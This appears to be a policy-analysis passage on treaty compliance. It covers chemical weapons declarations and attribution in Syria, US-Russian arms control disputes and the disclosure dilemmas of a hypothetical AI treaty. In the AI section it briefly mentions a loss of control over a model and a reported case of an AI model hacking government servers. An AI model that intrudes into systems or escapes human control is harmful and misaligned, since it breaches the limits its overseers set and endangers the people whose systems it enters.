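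A treaty body has to choose between confidential reporting and public naming when a government will talk only in confidence. If it publishes one state's confession, it will find it harder to persuade other states to report their own violations. None of the evidence on prisoners bears directly on this, because outsiders in those cases already knew about the abuse and didn't need the government to confess.

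The Chinese data suggest that timing can matter as much as method. Pressure worked while officials could still change course easily and largely failed once a court had committed the state to a position. If treaty breaches are similar, the best time to press Varland's ministers is before they file their December report. Once they have signed a false report, correcting it would mean admitting to a lie as well as to the excess.

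## Chemical weapons: confidential declarations and public attribution

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines confidential reporting with public naming. Its members declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations and keep most of their contents secret. Since 2018 the OPCW has had the power to announce who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It used both methods on the Syrian government then in power and has since dealt with that government's successor.

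### What members declare and who may see it

A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds, with their quantities and locations, and any plant that has made them since 1946. Each year members also declare civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics.

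The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the convention's rules on secrecy. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs to do its job, and must protect information about military as well as civil sites. A state that hands over a document may mark it as confidential at one of three levels: restricted, protected or highly protected. Guidance from the OPCW (2008) bases the choice of level mainly on how much damage disclosure could do to a state, a company or the convention, and how much advantage it could give to somebody else.

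Other member governments routinely receive the declarations. If Varland declared a nerve agent plant, the secretariat and the other parties would learn of it, but the public would not. The OPCW may publish general information about how the convention is working, and anything the state concerned agrees to release. It may release other confidential material only through procedures the members have approved, and only in "strict conformity with the needs of this Convention", according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

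Chemical companies wanted these rules because an inspector who walks through a plant may learn which catalyst it uses and how much product it gets from each tonne of raw material. Governments worried about military sites that had nothing to do with chemicals. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but in 1991 it retreated from this position, largely to protect its own secret programmes. Under the annex, a state may now tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to their visit, as long as it still shows that it is complying.

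Without confidentiality, some of the countries with the largest chemical industries might well have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But confidentiality also prevents outside scientists from testing a chemical declaration the way Clapham and Ivashchenko tested Japan's whaling returns, so verification depends almost entirely on the inspectors and the access they get.

### Syria declares its weapons

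On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people by the American estimate. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention 24 days after the attack. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, attributes the decision to Russian and American pressure and to the threat of air strikes. Syria had not broken the convention by holding chemical weapons before it joined, so the declaration it then made was not an admission of a breach.

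Syria's full declaration has never become public, but according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, OPCW documents showed that it covered 41 facilities at 23 sites. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of all the declared production facilities. The OPCW had certified only that Syria had got rid of what it had declared, but some people on social media concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

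An OPCW team began to find gaps in the declaration almost at once. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times to admit things it had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). The team raised 26 issues and resolved seven. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the 152nd of its monthly reports, describes the other 19 as involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared.

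The OPCW's director-general concluded in May 2026 that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Bab accepts that some of the omissions may have been innocent, and a government fighting a civil war could lose track of some barrels. The amendments resemble Iraq's admissions in the 1990s, which also came a piece at a time under questioning.

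A treaty body can publicly name a state while keeping that state's declaration confidential. In its monthly reports, the OPCW said for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete, but it did not publish the declaration.

### Investigators who could not assign blame

The United Nations team that investigated Ghouta confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. The OPCW created its own fact-finding mission in 2014, after reports of chlorine being dropped on villages, and gave it the same limit. Witnesses described helicopters, which the rebels did not have, so readers could infer that the government was responsible even though the mission could not say so.

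In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 the mechanism attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one sulphur mustard attack to the Islamic State group. It then investigated the sarin attack of April 2017 on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia cast two more vetoes in November, which ended the mechanism.

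Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples and witnesses from rebel-held territory. The investigators had visited the airbase from which the Syrian aircraft supposedly took off but had taken no samples there. These were real weaknesses, although the town was too dangerous to visit. The laboratory evidence was harder to dismiss. Syria had given up its stock of a sarin ingredient in 2014, and the OPCW had kept samples. Impurities in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun matched that stock.

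Syria's own disclosure therefore helped investigators blame it for an attack three years later. This is awkward for a treaty that relies on states to be honest, because a government that plans to keep some of its weapons now has a reason to hand over as little as possible of the rest.

### The vote of June 2018

With the Security Council blocked, Britain and its allies asked the members of the OPCW to take over the job. At a special session on 27 June 2018, they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the required two-thirds of votes cast. The OPCW then set up an Investigation and Identification Team to examine attacks that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely and that the joint mechanism had not reported on.

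Russia, Iran and others argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. They said the 2018 decision rewrote the convention and should have gone through the formal amendment procedure, which lets a single state block a change. Supporters replied that the convention gives the members' conference broad authority to ensure compliance. They could also point to its existing rules on investigating alleged use, which require inspectors to report any information they find about a weapon's origin. The decision uses similar language. This weakens Russia's legal objection, though naming an air force goes further than reporting an impurity in a sample.

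The team's first four reports covered six attacks.

| Report | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017: sarin twice and chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018: chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015: sulphur mustard | Islamic State |

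The team based each finding on "reasonable grounds to believe" it was true, a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The team had no access to the Syrian bases involved because Assad's government refused to cooperate.

The Douma investigation was the most contentious. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the fact-finding mission's conclusion that chlorine had been used there, and WikiLeaks published internal OPCW documents in 2019. Russia maintained that rebels had staged the attack and treated the leaks as proof that the OPCW had doctored its findings. An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found in 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality and had not seen much of the later evidence. The identification team then considered and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. Confidentiality made the dispute harder to settle, because outsiders could read the leaked papers but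 not the whole file.

Governments also publish their own attributions. In its compliance reports, for example, the United States accuses Russia of using chemical weapons. The OPCW's findings had a different status because its members could act on them together.

### From attribution to suspension

The report on Ltamenah gave OPCW members a new argument that Syria's declaration was false, which they could make without publishing the declaration. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the OPCW's Executive Council reasoned that if the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, Syria could not have declared and destroyed all its sarin by 2014.

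On 9 July 2020 the council voted by 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did not meet any of these requirements.

The conference of all OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021. Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a penalty on a member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

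The penalty was light: Syria lost its votes and its rights to stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation, but it was still a member and could attend meetings. A full confession would have hurt Assad's government much more, because it would have meant giving up the remaining weapons and supplying evidence for war crimes trials. In terms of the earlier inequality, the harm from confessing had become enormous, while the extra harm from staying silent was the loss of a few votes in The Hague. Public attribution may even have made confession less likely, since any sarin that Syria admitted to hiding would now support a charge of having used it.

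### What the new authorities have disclosed

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus two months later and called the visit "a reset" after eleven years of obstruction. Inspectors began work in March 2025. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the new authorities gave inspectors full access to sites and personnel.

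Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others. By late May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. They had also tested buried barrels, which contained two chemical warfare agents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

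| | Assad's government | The authorities since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Amended it 20 times by October 2024 and left it incomplete | Added more sites, materials and munitions in June 2026, with work continuing |
| Documents | Kept many from inspectors for over a decade | Handed over about 100,000 by October 2026 |
| Weapons destroyed under OPCW verification | None after 2014 | 42 aerial bombs in August 2026 and a first missile in November |

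The figure for documents comes from Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, and the report of the missile comes from Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. Both wrote for Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in presenting the government as cooperative. The evidence that the bombs were destroyed does not depend on the agency's word, because Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, confirmed it to the members on 24 November. She added that inspectors had found more suspected equipment earlier that month.

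Syria's declaration is still incomplete. The OPCW had 19 unresolved issues with it in June 2025 and the same number on 29 June 2026. The unchanged total is less discouraging than it looks, because the OPCW has begun to reassess the whole programme, and a new find can add as many issues as it resolves.

The new authorities also lack money and equipment. The OPCW has listed what they need to reach suspected sites safely and to store and destroy what they find. By May 2026, members had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's trust fund for work in Syria. Fighting in the region forced inspectors to leave for some weeks in March. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site the OPCW already knew about. Syria's army opened an investigation, and the government described the preliminary findings in a monthly report to the OPCW. That report is the closest the new authorities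 have come to reporting a failure of their own, but inspectors had visited the area in January, so the disappearance would have been hard to conceal.

### Why disclosure increased

Confidentiality can't explain the change, because Assad's government had the same protection and did not use it. Confidentiality may have made it easier for Syria to hand over archives that describe how to make nerve agents, but the new authorities have publicised many of their disclosures themselves.

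The timing also counts against publicity as the main cause. The OPCW criticised Syria's declaration every month for years, named its air force in 2020 and suspended its rights in 2021. Syria kept making small amendments to its declaration but did not open its programme until the months after Assad's fall.

Syria's change of government best explains its cooperation with inspectors. Every bomb they find is evidence against Assad, not against the people now in power, who fought him. Creamer and Simmons suggested a similar explanation for why new democracies write more self-critical reports on torture, and an adviser to Boris Yeltsin revealed the Soviet whaling fraud. In all three cases, officials were disclosing offences that other people had committed.

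The new authorities also wanted foreign governments to lift sanctions and recognise them, and they needed help with dangerous material that armed groups might steal. On 8 July 2026 the American administration sent Congress its decision to rescind Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. The OPCW restored Syria's rights the next day. Because the leaders and their incentives changed together, this case alone can't show how much the change of leaders would have achieved without these rewards.

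It also does not show that the new authorities would be equally frank about a chemical weapon of their own. Varland's ministers would find it much easier to report broken filters that their predecessors had neglected than ones they themselves had chosen not to repair.

### What public attribution achieved

Attribution did not end the chemical attacks. The joint mechanism publicly blamed the Syrian government in August and October 2016, and the sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun followed in March and April 2017. The OPCW's identification team published its first report in April 2020, two years after the last attack covered by its first four reports. American, British and French air strikes in April 2018 and the government's recapture of the Damascus suburbs are more likely reasons for the decline in attacks, though attribution may have discouraged other governments in ways nobody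 can observe.

It also failed to make Assad's government disclose its programme. But the weapons found in May 2026 confirmed the investigators' central point, that Syria's declaration was false, as the OPCW had said publicly for years. They also make Russia's general denials much harder to believe, though they do not prove who carried out any particular attack.

The suspension became useful after the government changed, because Assad had shown little interest in recovering Syria's vote but his successors wanted it back. The other members could return it without giving anything up. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing all the measures set in 2020. In November 2025 the members allowed the council to restore them earlier in light of progress. The council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The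 German broadcaster DW reported that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances".

Members thus rewarded Syria for cooperating, even though it had not yet met the original conditions. That was probably sensible, since a new government that works hard and gets nothing in return may stop cooperating. The decision also gives the next suspended state some hope of easier terms, although the members said in 2025 that they were not setting a precedent.

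The investigations may still lead to trials. The OPCW passes information to a UN body that collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria. Restoring Syria's rights did not affect anyone's criminal liability. Abdulghany wants inspectors to document each site and take samples before Syria destroys what is there, because the bombs may be needed as evidence in court.

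## United States and Russia: private commissions and public accusations

Syria answered to an organisation with its own inspectors, laboratories and voting rules. The United States and Russia have no such body to decide whether one of them has broken a treaty on nuclear forces. Since 1972 they have raised complaints privately, in commissions that their treaties set up, and have also accused each other in public.

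### The two commissions

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to oversee the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an agreement on missile launchers. Each sent a commissioner and a small staff to Geneva, and their discussions stayed private unless both sides agreed to publish them. The commissioners dealt with doubts about compliance, and either government could volunteer information to reassure the other. The commission could therefore have received confidential self-reports, but usually a government explained its conduct after the other had complained.

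Private discussion was most useful where a rule was vague. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years concerned activities that the treaty neither clearly allowed nor clearly banned, and the two governments wrote agreed statements to settle them. This fits the managerial school's account, since unclear language caused the disputes and discussion settled them.

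Deliberate breaches were harder to handle. In 1985 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and complained that the real problem was violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that many in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap the commission. Commissioners also had little authority to admit what their governments were denying.

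New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had a similar body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It could agree on technical changes but could not alter either side's substantive rights, according to the U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010). The two governments also exchanged declarations that included the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The treaty restricted what they could publish from these declarations and required them to consult in the commission about releasing more.

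### The reports to Congress

Public accusations became regular in 1984. In 1979, while seeking Senate approval for a second strategic arms agreement, the Carter administration had conceded that the Soviet Union repeatedly exploited ambiguities in earlier ones. Congress later asked for a report on Soviet compliance, and President Reagan delivered the first in January 1984. Ford (2020) recalls in a State Department paper, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, that the early reports covered only the Soviet Union. A 1994 law extended them to other countries.

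The report is due each year by 15 April, according to PolicyRisk's *§2593a Annual Report to Congress*, a summary of the law. The State Department writes it, officially for certain congressional committees, and the head of American intelligence must agree to the text. Everyone else, including allied governments and Moscow, can read an unclassified version, but some findings appear only in secret annexes. The department uses the word "violation" when it has reached a conclusion and "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain.

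The State Department also assesses its own government, and its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) found that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024. A government that judges both itself and its rival is a less credible source than the OPCW's investigators. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that the 2020 edition assigned blame with little evidence, while the Trump administration was abandoning its own arms control commitments.

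Moscow has replied with accusations against Washington. In the 1980s it claimed that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the ABM Treaty.

Ford argues that Moscow has breached treaties more often when its relations with Washington were bad. He finds many breaches in the early 1980s, fewer as the Cold War ended, and more again from the 2000s. But his evidence comes from the American reports, and American officials may look harder for violations, and write about them more bluntly, when relations are bad.

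### The Krasnoyarsk radar

American intelligence detected the radar at Krasnoyarsk in July 1983. The US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart in the private commission that it violated the ABM Treaty. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* took this from a secret American study. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar would track space launches, but the study concluded that it could not.

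The United States made the accusation public before the end of the year, so private talks had only a few months to work on their own. In *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission, Everard argues that public allegations of Soviet cheating made it harder for the commission to resolve them. That is plausible, but the Reagan administration was also playing down the commission's role, so keeping the allegations private might not have been enough to resolve them there.

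The accusation gained credibility because many Americans who favoured arms control agreed with it, and Moscow could not easily dismiss them as enemies of the treaty. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, lists several of them, including Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty.

After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet Union offered compromises. It let members of Congress visit the site, proposed that an international staff run the radar, and later gave the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The United States wanted the radar torn down. In August 1988, a review meeting in Geneva ended without agreement, and the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union did so. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the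 United States was also considering whether to declare a "material breach", a legal finding that would give it grounds to leave the treaty.

Publicity seems to have made it harder for the Soviet Union to back down. That autumn, an ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the radar had become "very much a matter of 'face'". In the newspaper's article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, he said the Americans were determined to extract an admission and the Soviets were equally determined not to give one.

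In private, both governments were more flexible. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, discussed letting the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and salvage some of its investment for other uses, with the two governments issuing a joint statement on the ABM Treaty. A Soviet paper for a summit meeting suggested offering, as a last resort, to dismantle the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

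In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, reported privately to Secretary of State James Baker that the station was an early-warning radar, built where it was for convenience and to save money. In October he reported it publicly, telling the Soviet parliament that the station was as big as the Egyptian pyramids and "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. By 1991 the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle it.

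The State Department credited its own firmness. But it had made the same accusation since 1983, so the accusation alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union gave way in 1989. By then, Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic forces, and the United States had made removal of the radar a condition. Admitting the breach also removed an American argument for missile defence, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out at the time. Earlier leaders had approved the radar, which probably made the breach easier to admit, just as Syria's new authorities later found it easy to disclose Assad's weapons.

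Publicity may still have mattered by limiting Washington's options. Once several well-known Democrats and Republicans had called the radar a violation, any president would have found it hard to ask the Senate to approve a new treaty while the radar stood. Myrick and Weinstein suggest that publicity worked in much the same way in the campaign to free twenty women.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its early history suggests that quiet complaints can work. According to Ford, by 1988 the Soviet Union had dealt with some problems that American diplomats had raised, without admitting that it had broken any rules.

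By 2004 Russia openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty. It secretly began developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, and started flight tests in 2008. Yet American compliance reports from 2010 to 2013 recorded no INF issues.

American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. On 29 January 2014 the *New York Times* reported their concerns, and the next day the State Department confirmed that it had discussed a possible violation with Russia and with NATO allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*. In July the department publicly found Russia in violation, which Russia denied.

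The public finding contained very little detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that the State Department had not named the missile or dated the violation. Drawing on news reports, it could only suggest that the weapon might be part of a system called the Iskander-K. American officials did not publicly confirm the missile's Russian name until late 2017.

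The United States told Russia much more in private than it said in public. According to an account of the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), American officials raised the missile more than thirty times and gave Russia the dates and coordinates of tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the United States also called a meeting of the treaty's private commission in October 2016. Russia still did not admit a breach.

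President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Six weeks later his director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, gave the fullest public account of the evidence, published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a country to test some missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to use them at sea or from aircraft. Coats said that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at a range well over 500 kilometres, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a shorter range. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty prohibited.

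In January 2019, at an event covered by the American broadcaster VOA, Russia displayed the missile and gave its range as 480 kilometres, which spectators could not verify by looking at it. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target missiles and armed drones, and said that launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States denied this. But sixteen days after leaving the treaty, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same type of launcher, which made the charge about the Romanian site look a little stronger.

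| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | 1983 | May 2013 |
| Public accusation | Later in 1983 | July 2014 |
| Moscow's defence | It would track objects in space | Its range was below the limit |
| Change of leader in Moscow | Gorbachev took power in 1985 | None after the complaint |
| Outcome | Admission in October 1989, then dismantling | Denial, and US withdrawal in August 2019 |

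The United States used both private and public pressure in each dispute, and each dispute lasted a little over six years, so the different results probably had more to do with what Moscow wanted. Gorbachev wanted another treaty and could give up the radar with modest military loss. Vladimir Putin's government disliked the INF Treaty and was putting a new weapon into service. Its gain from continuing the breach, *B* in the confession inequality, was therefore large.

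A more detailed accusation in 2014 might have done more. The history of the 9M729 can't show whether it would have, because the United States published its best evidence only after it had decided to leave the treaty.

### Why states keep their evidence to themselves

If Merrin publishes the time and place of a secret missile test in Varland, Varland's engineers will learn something about Merrin's satellites and may hide the next test better. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. The danger here is that the accuser will lose its means of detecting breaches, whereas their earlier article was concerned that publicised breaches might spread.

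They propose that governments share the intelligence with an international organisation that can keep it secret. The organisation can analyse the evidence, send its own inspectors and act on what they find. Confidentiality then benefits the accusing state rather than a state that has a violation of its own to report.

Carnegie and Carson tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency and with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that governments shared more intelligence with the agency once it became better at protecting secrets. The number of undeclared nuclear facilities also fell, according to a summary of the article.

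The finding on sharing is the more convincing of the two because it follows more directly from the argument. The agency also gained new inspection powers after 1991, which may explain part of the fall in undeclared facilities. The count of these facilities is also uncertain because it omits any that remain undiscovered.

States that supply intelligence to an organisation gain some influence over what it investigates, and other members cannot check the evidence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also warns that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

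Washington and Moscow can't use this solution in their own disputes, because their commissions have no independent staff to receive the intelligence. Anything American officials reveal there goes straight to the state they are accusing. When they privately gave Russia the coordinates of its missile tests, they gave the evidence to the people who could best use it to get better at hiding such tests. This helps to explain why a private commission may be a poor place to prove a deliberate breach.

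### New START and its expiry

New START had long been the exception to these quarrels. In June 2020 Ford wrote that the State Department had consistently found Russia in compliance with New START, even while accusing it of breaking the INF Treaty. Russia was evidently willing to comply with a treaty that suited it, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It then put off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty, partly because it would not meet in the commission. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month.

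According to the U.S. State Department, the United States responded during 2023 by withholding its twice-yearly data, treaty notifications and missile-test flight data from Russia, and by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It kept to the limits on weapons and offered to reverse these measures if Russia complied again, but Russia did not. Each government's confidential declarations had depended on the other's, so a dispute over compliance ended much of the disclosure on both sides.

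New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both countries respect its main limits for another year, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States wanted a different agreement because New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. He also cited "serial Russian violations" and the growth of other countries' arsenals.

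DiNanno also accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling, which muffles the shock waves that monitors listen for. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that he cited the annual compliance report as evidence that Russia had also tested, but did not elaborate. He added that Trump was prepared to resume American nuclear testing because of these violations, according to The Washington Times (2026).

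Formal talks were slow to follow. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on arms control and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly that year, on the sidelines of other gatherings, to discuss the testing charge, but it reports no result.

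The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), sets no limits on weapons and does not mention past violations or inspections.

### Allies and withdrawal

Public accusation rarely seems to have corrected conduct by itself. Krasnoyarsk is the strongest example of it working, and even there the Soviet Union gave way only when it wanted another treaty. Accusations did more to inform allies and prepare the United States to leave agreements than to change conduct.

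There is fairly good evidence on how the United States dealt with its allies, although it did much of this in private. It told NATO members about the new Russian missile before publicly accusing Russia of a violation. After Trump announced the withdrawal, Coats went to Brussels to brief allied defence and intelligence officials, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. NATO's foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that Russia had violated the treaty. In February 2026 the State Department briefed the embassies of China, Russia and several allies on DiNanno's speech the day he gave it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

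Accusations also have a legal use, because under international law a material breach by one party to a treaty can allow the other to suspend or end it. The United States threatened to declare a material breach over the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1988 and declared one over the 9M729 missile in 2018. It withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, saying that Russia was still in breach, according to Taheran's timeline.

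The Obama administration found that Russia had violated the INF Treaty but stayed in it, and both it and the first Trump administration spent years asking Russia to comply, which suggests that the charges were not a pretext for leaving. The violation made withdrawal easier to justify, but American leaders had other reasons to want it. In 2018 Trump also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

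An accusation can be less effective at changing a state's conduct when it is linked to withdrawal from the treaty. If a state expects its accuser to leave a missile treaty regardless, it has little reason to dismantle its forbidden missiles. In 1988 the United States threatened to leave the ABM Treaty, but it also offered the prospect of a new agreement that Gorbachev wanted. In 2018 it gave Russia a final sixty days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty, which both governments were ready to abandon.

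## What an admission tells a rival about AI capability

When the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, the United States learned little about the radar, which US intelligence agencies had known about for six years. An admission about artificial intelligence could tell a rival much more. Outsiders can see a data centre, but not what its computers are doing or how well the resulting system works. Capability exposure is what a rival learns about a state's technical ability from that state's report. It gives states a reason to stay silent that Russia did not have when it reported on refrigerator chemicals.

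Suppose Varland and Merrin sign an AI treaty. It limits how much computation a developer may use in a training run, the process of building a modern AI model, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model until it performs well. The treaty also bans models with certain dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Each state must declare its large data centres and keep its models under human control.

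### Four admissions

Varland could break this treaty in at least four ways, and Merrin would learn something different from each admission.

| What Varland admits | What Merrin learns | What Merrin might do |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above the computing limit | How many chips Varland has and how large a run it can manage | Speed up its own programme, or withdraw from the treaty to match the run |
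| A model that passed a capability threshold with less computation than expected | That Varland has better methods | Copy them, by research or theft |
| An undeclared data centre | Where it is | Sabotage it |
| A loss of control over a model | That Varland's safeguards are weak | Sabotage the project, steal the model, or speed up while Varland repairs the damage |

The second admission could help Merrin even if Varland kept the method secret, because Merrin's engineers would know that such a method existed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the release surprised senior American officials. Merrin might also conclude that a limit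 on computation no longer restrained Varland, and leave the treaty.

A rival's reaction to a loss of control is harder to predict. Merrin might not believe the report, or might think Varland was exaggerating the danger to slow others down. When American technology leaders warned in September 2026 that AI could destroy humanity, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The news may also come out without an admission. Later that month, reports that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers appeared on the second day of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026).

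An early admission reveals more than a late one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical model of competing AI companies, assumes that others see a company's new capabilities only after a lag, when the company deploys them. If Varland reports a forbidden model during that lag, Merrin gets early warning of what it can do. Waiting until the model is in use would reveal much less, but it would leave the other parties little time to act.

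### Coe and Vaynman's argument

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states could prove they were complying with a treaty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but refuse because the inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy. They therefore find the common explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or by building arms of its own than by keeping the treaty. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement.

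Their model shows how much monitoring a treaty needs. A state that cheats spends *k* on a secret weapon, and the effort succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Let *W* be what the state gains by having the weapon, compared with its position if the treaty collapses. Let *G* be the total saving from the treaty, the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. With *p* as the chance that monitors detect the effort in that period and δ as the weight given to the next period, the state will comply if

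δ[λ + *p*(1 − λ)]*G* ≥ δλ*W* − *k*.

The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, either because the weapon appears or because monitors catch the effort before it succeeds. Suppose δ is 0.9, *k* is 1, *G* is 20 and *W* is 50. If the effort has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must have at least a 31 per cent chance of catching it. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, they need at least a 91 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a weapon that a state can develop quickly needs much closer monitoring.

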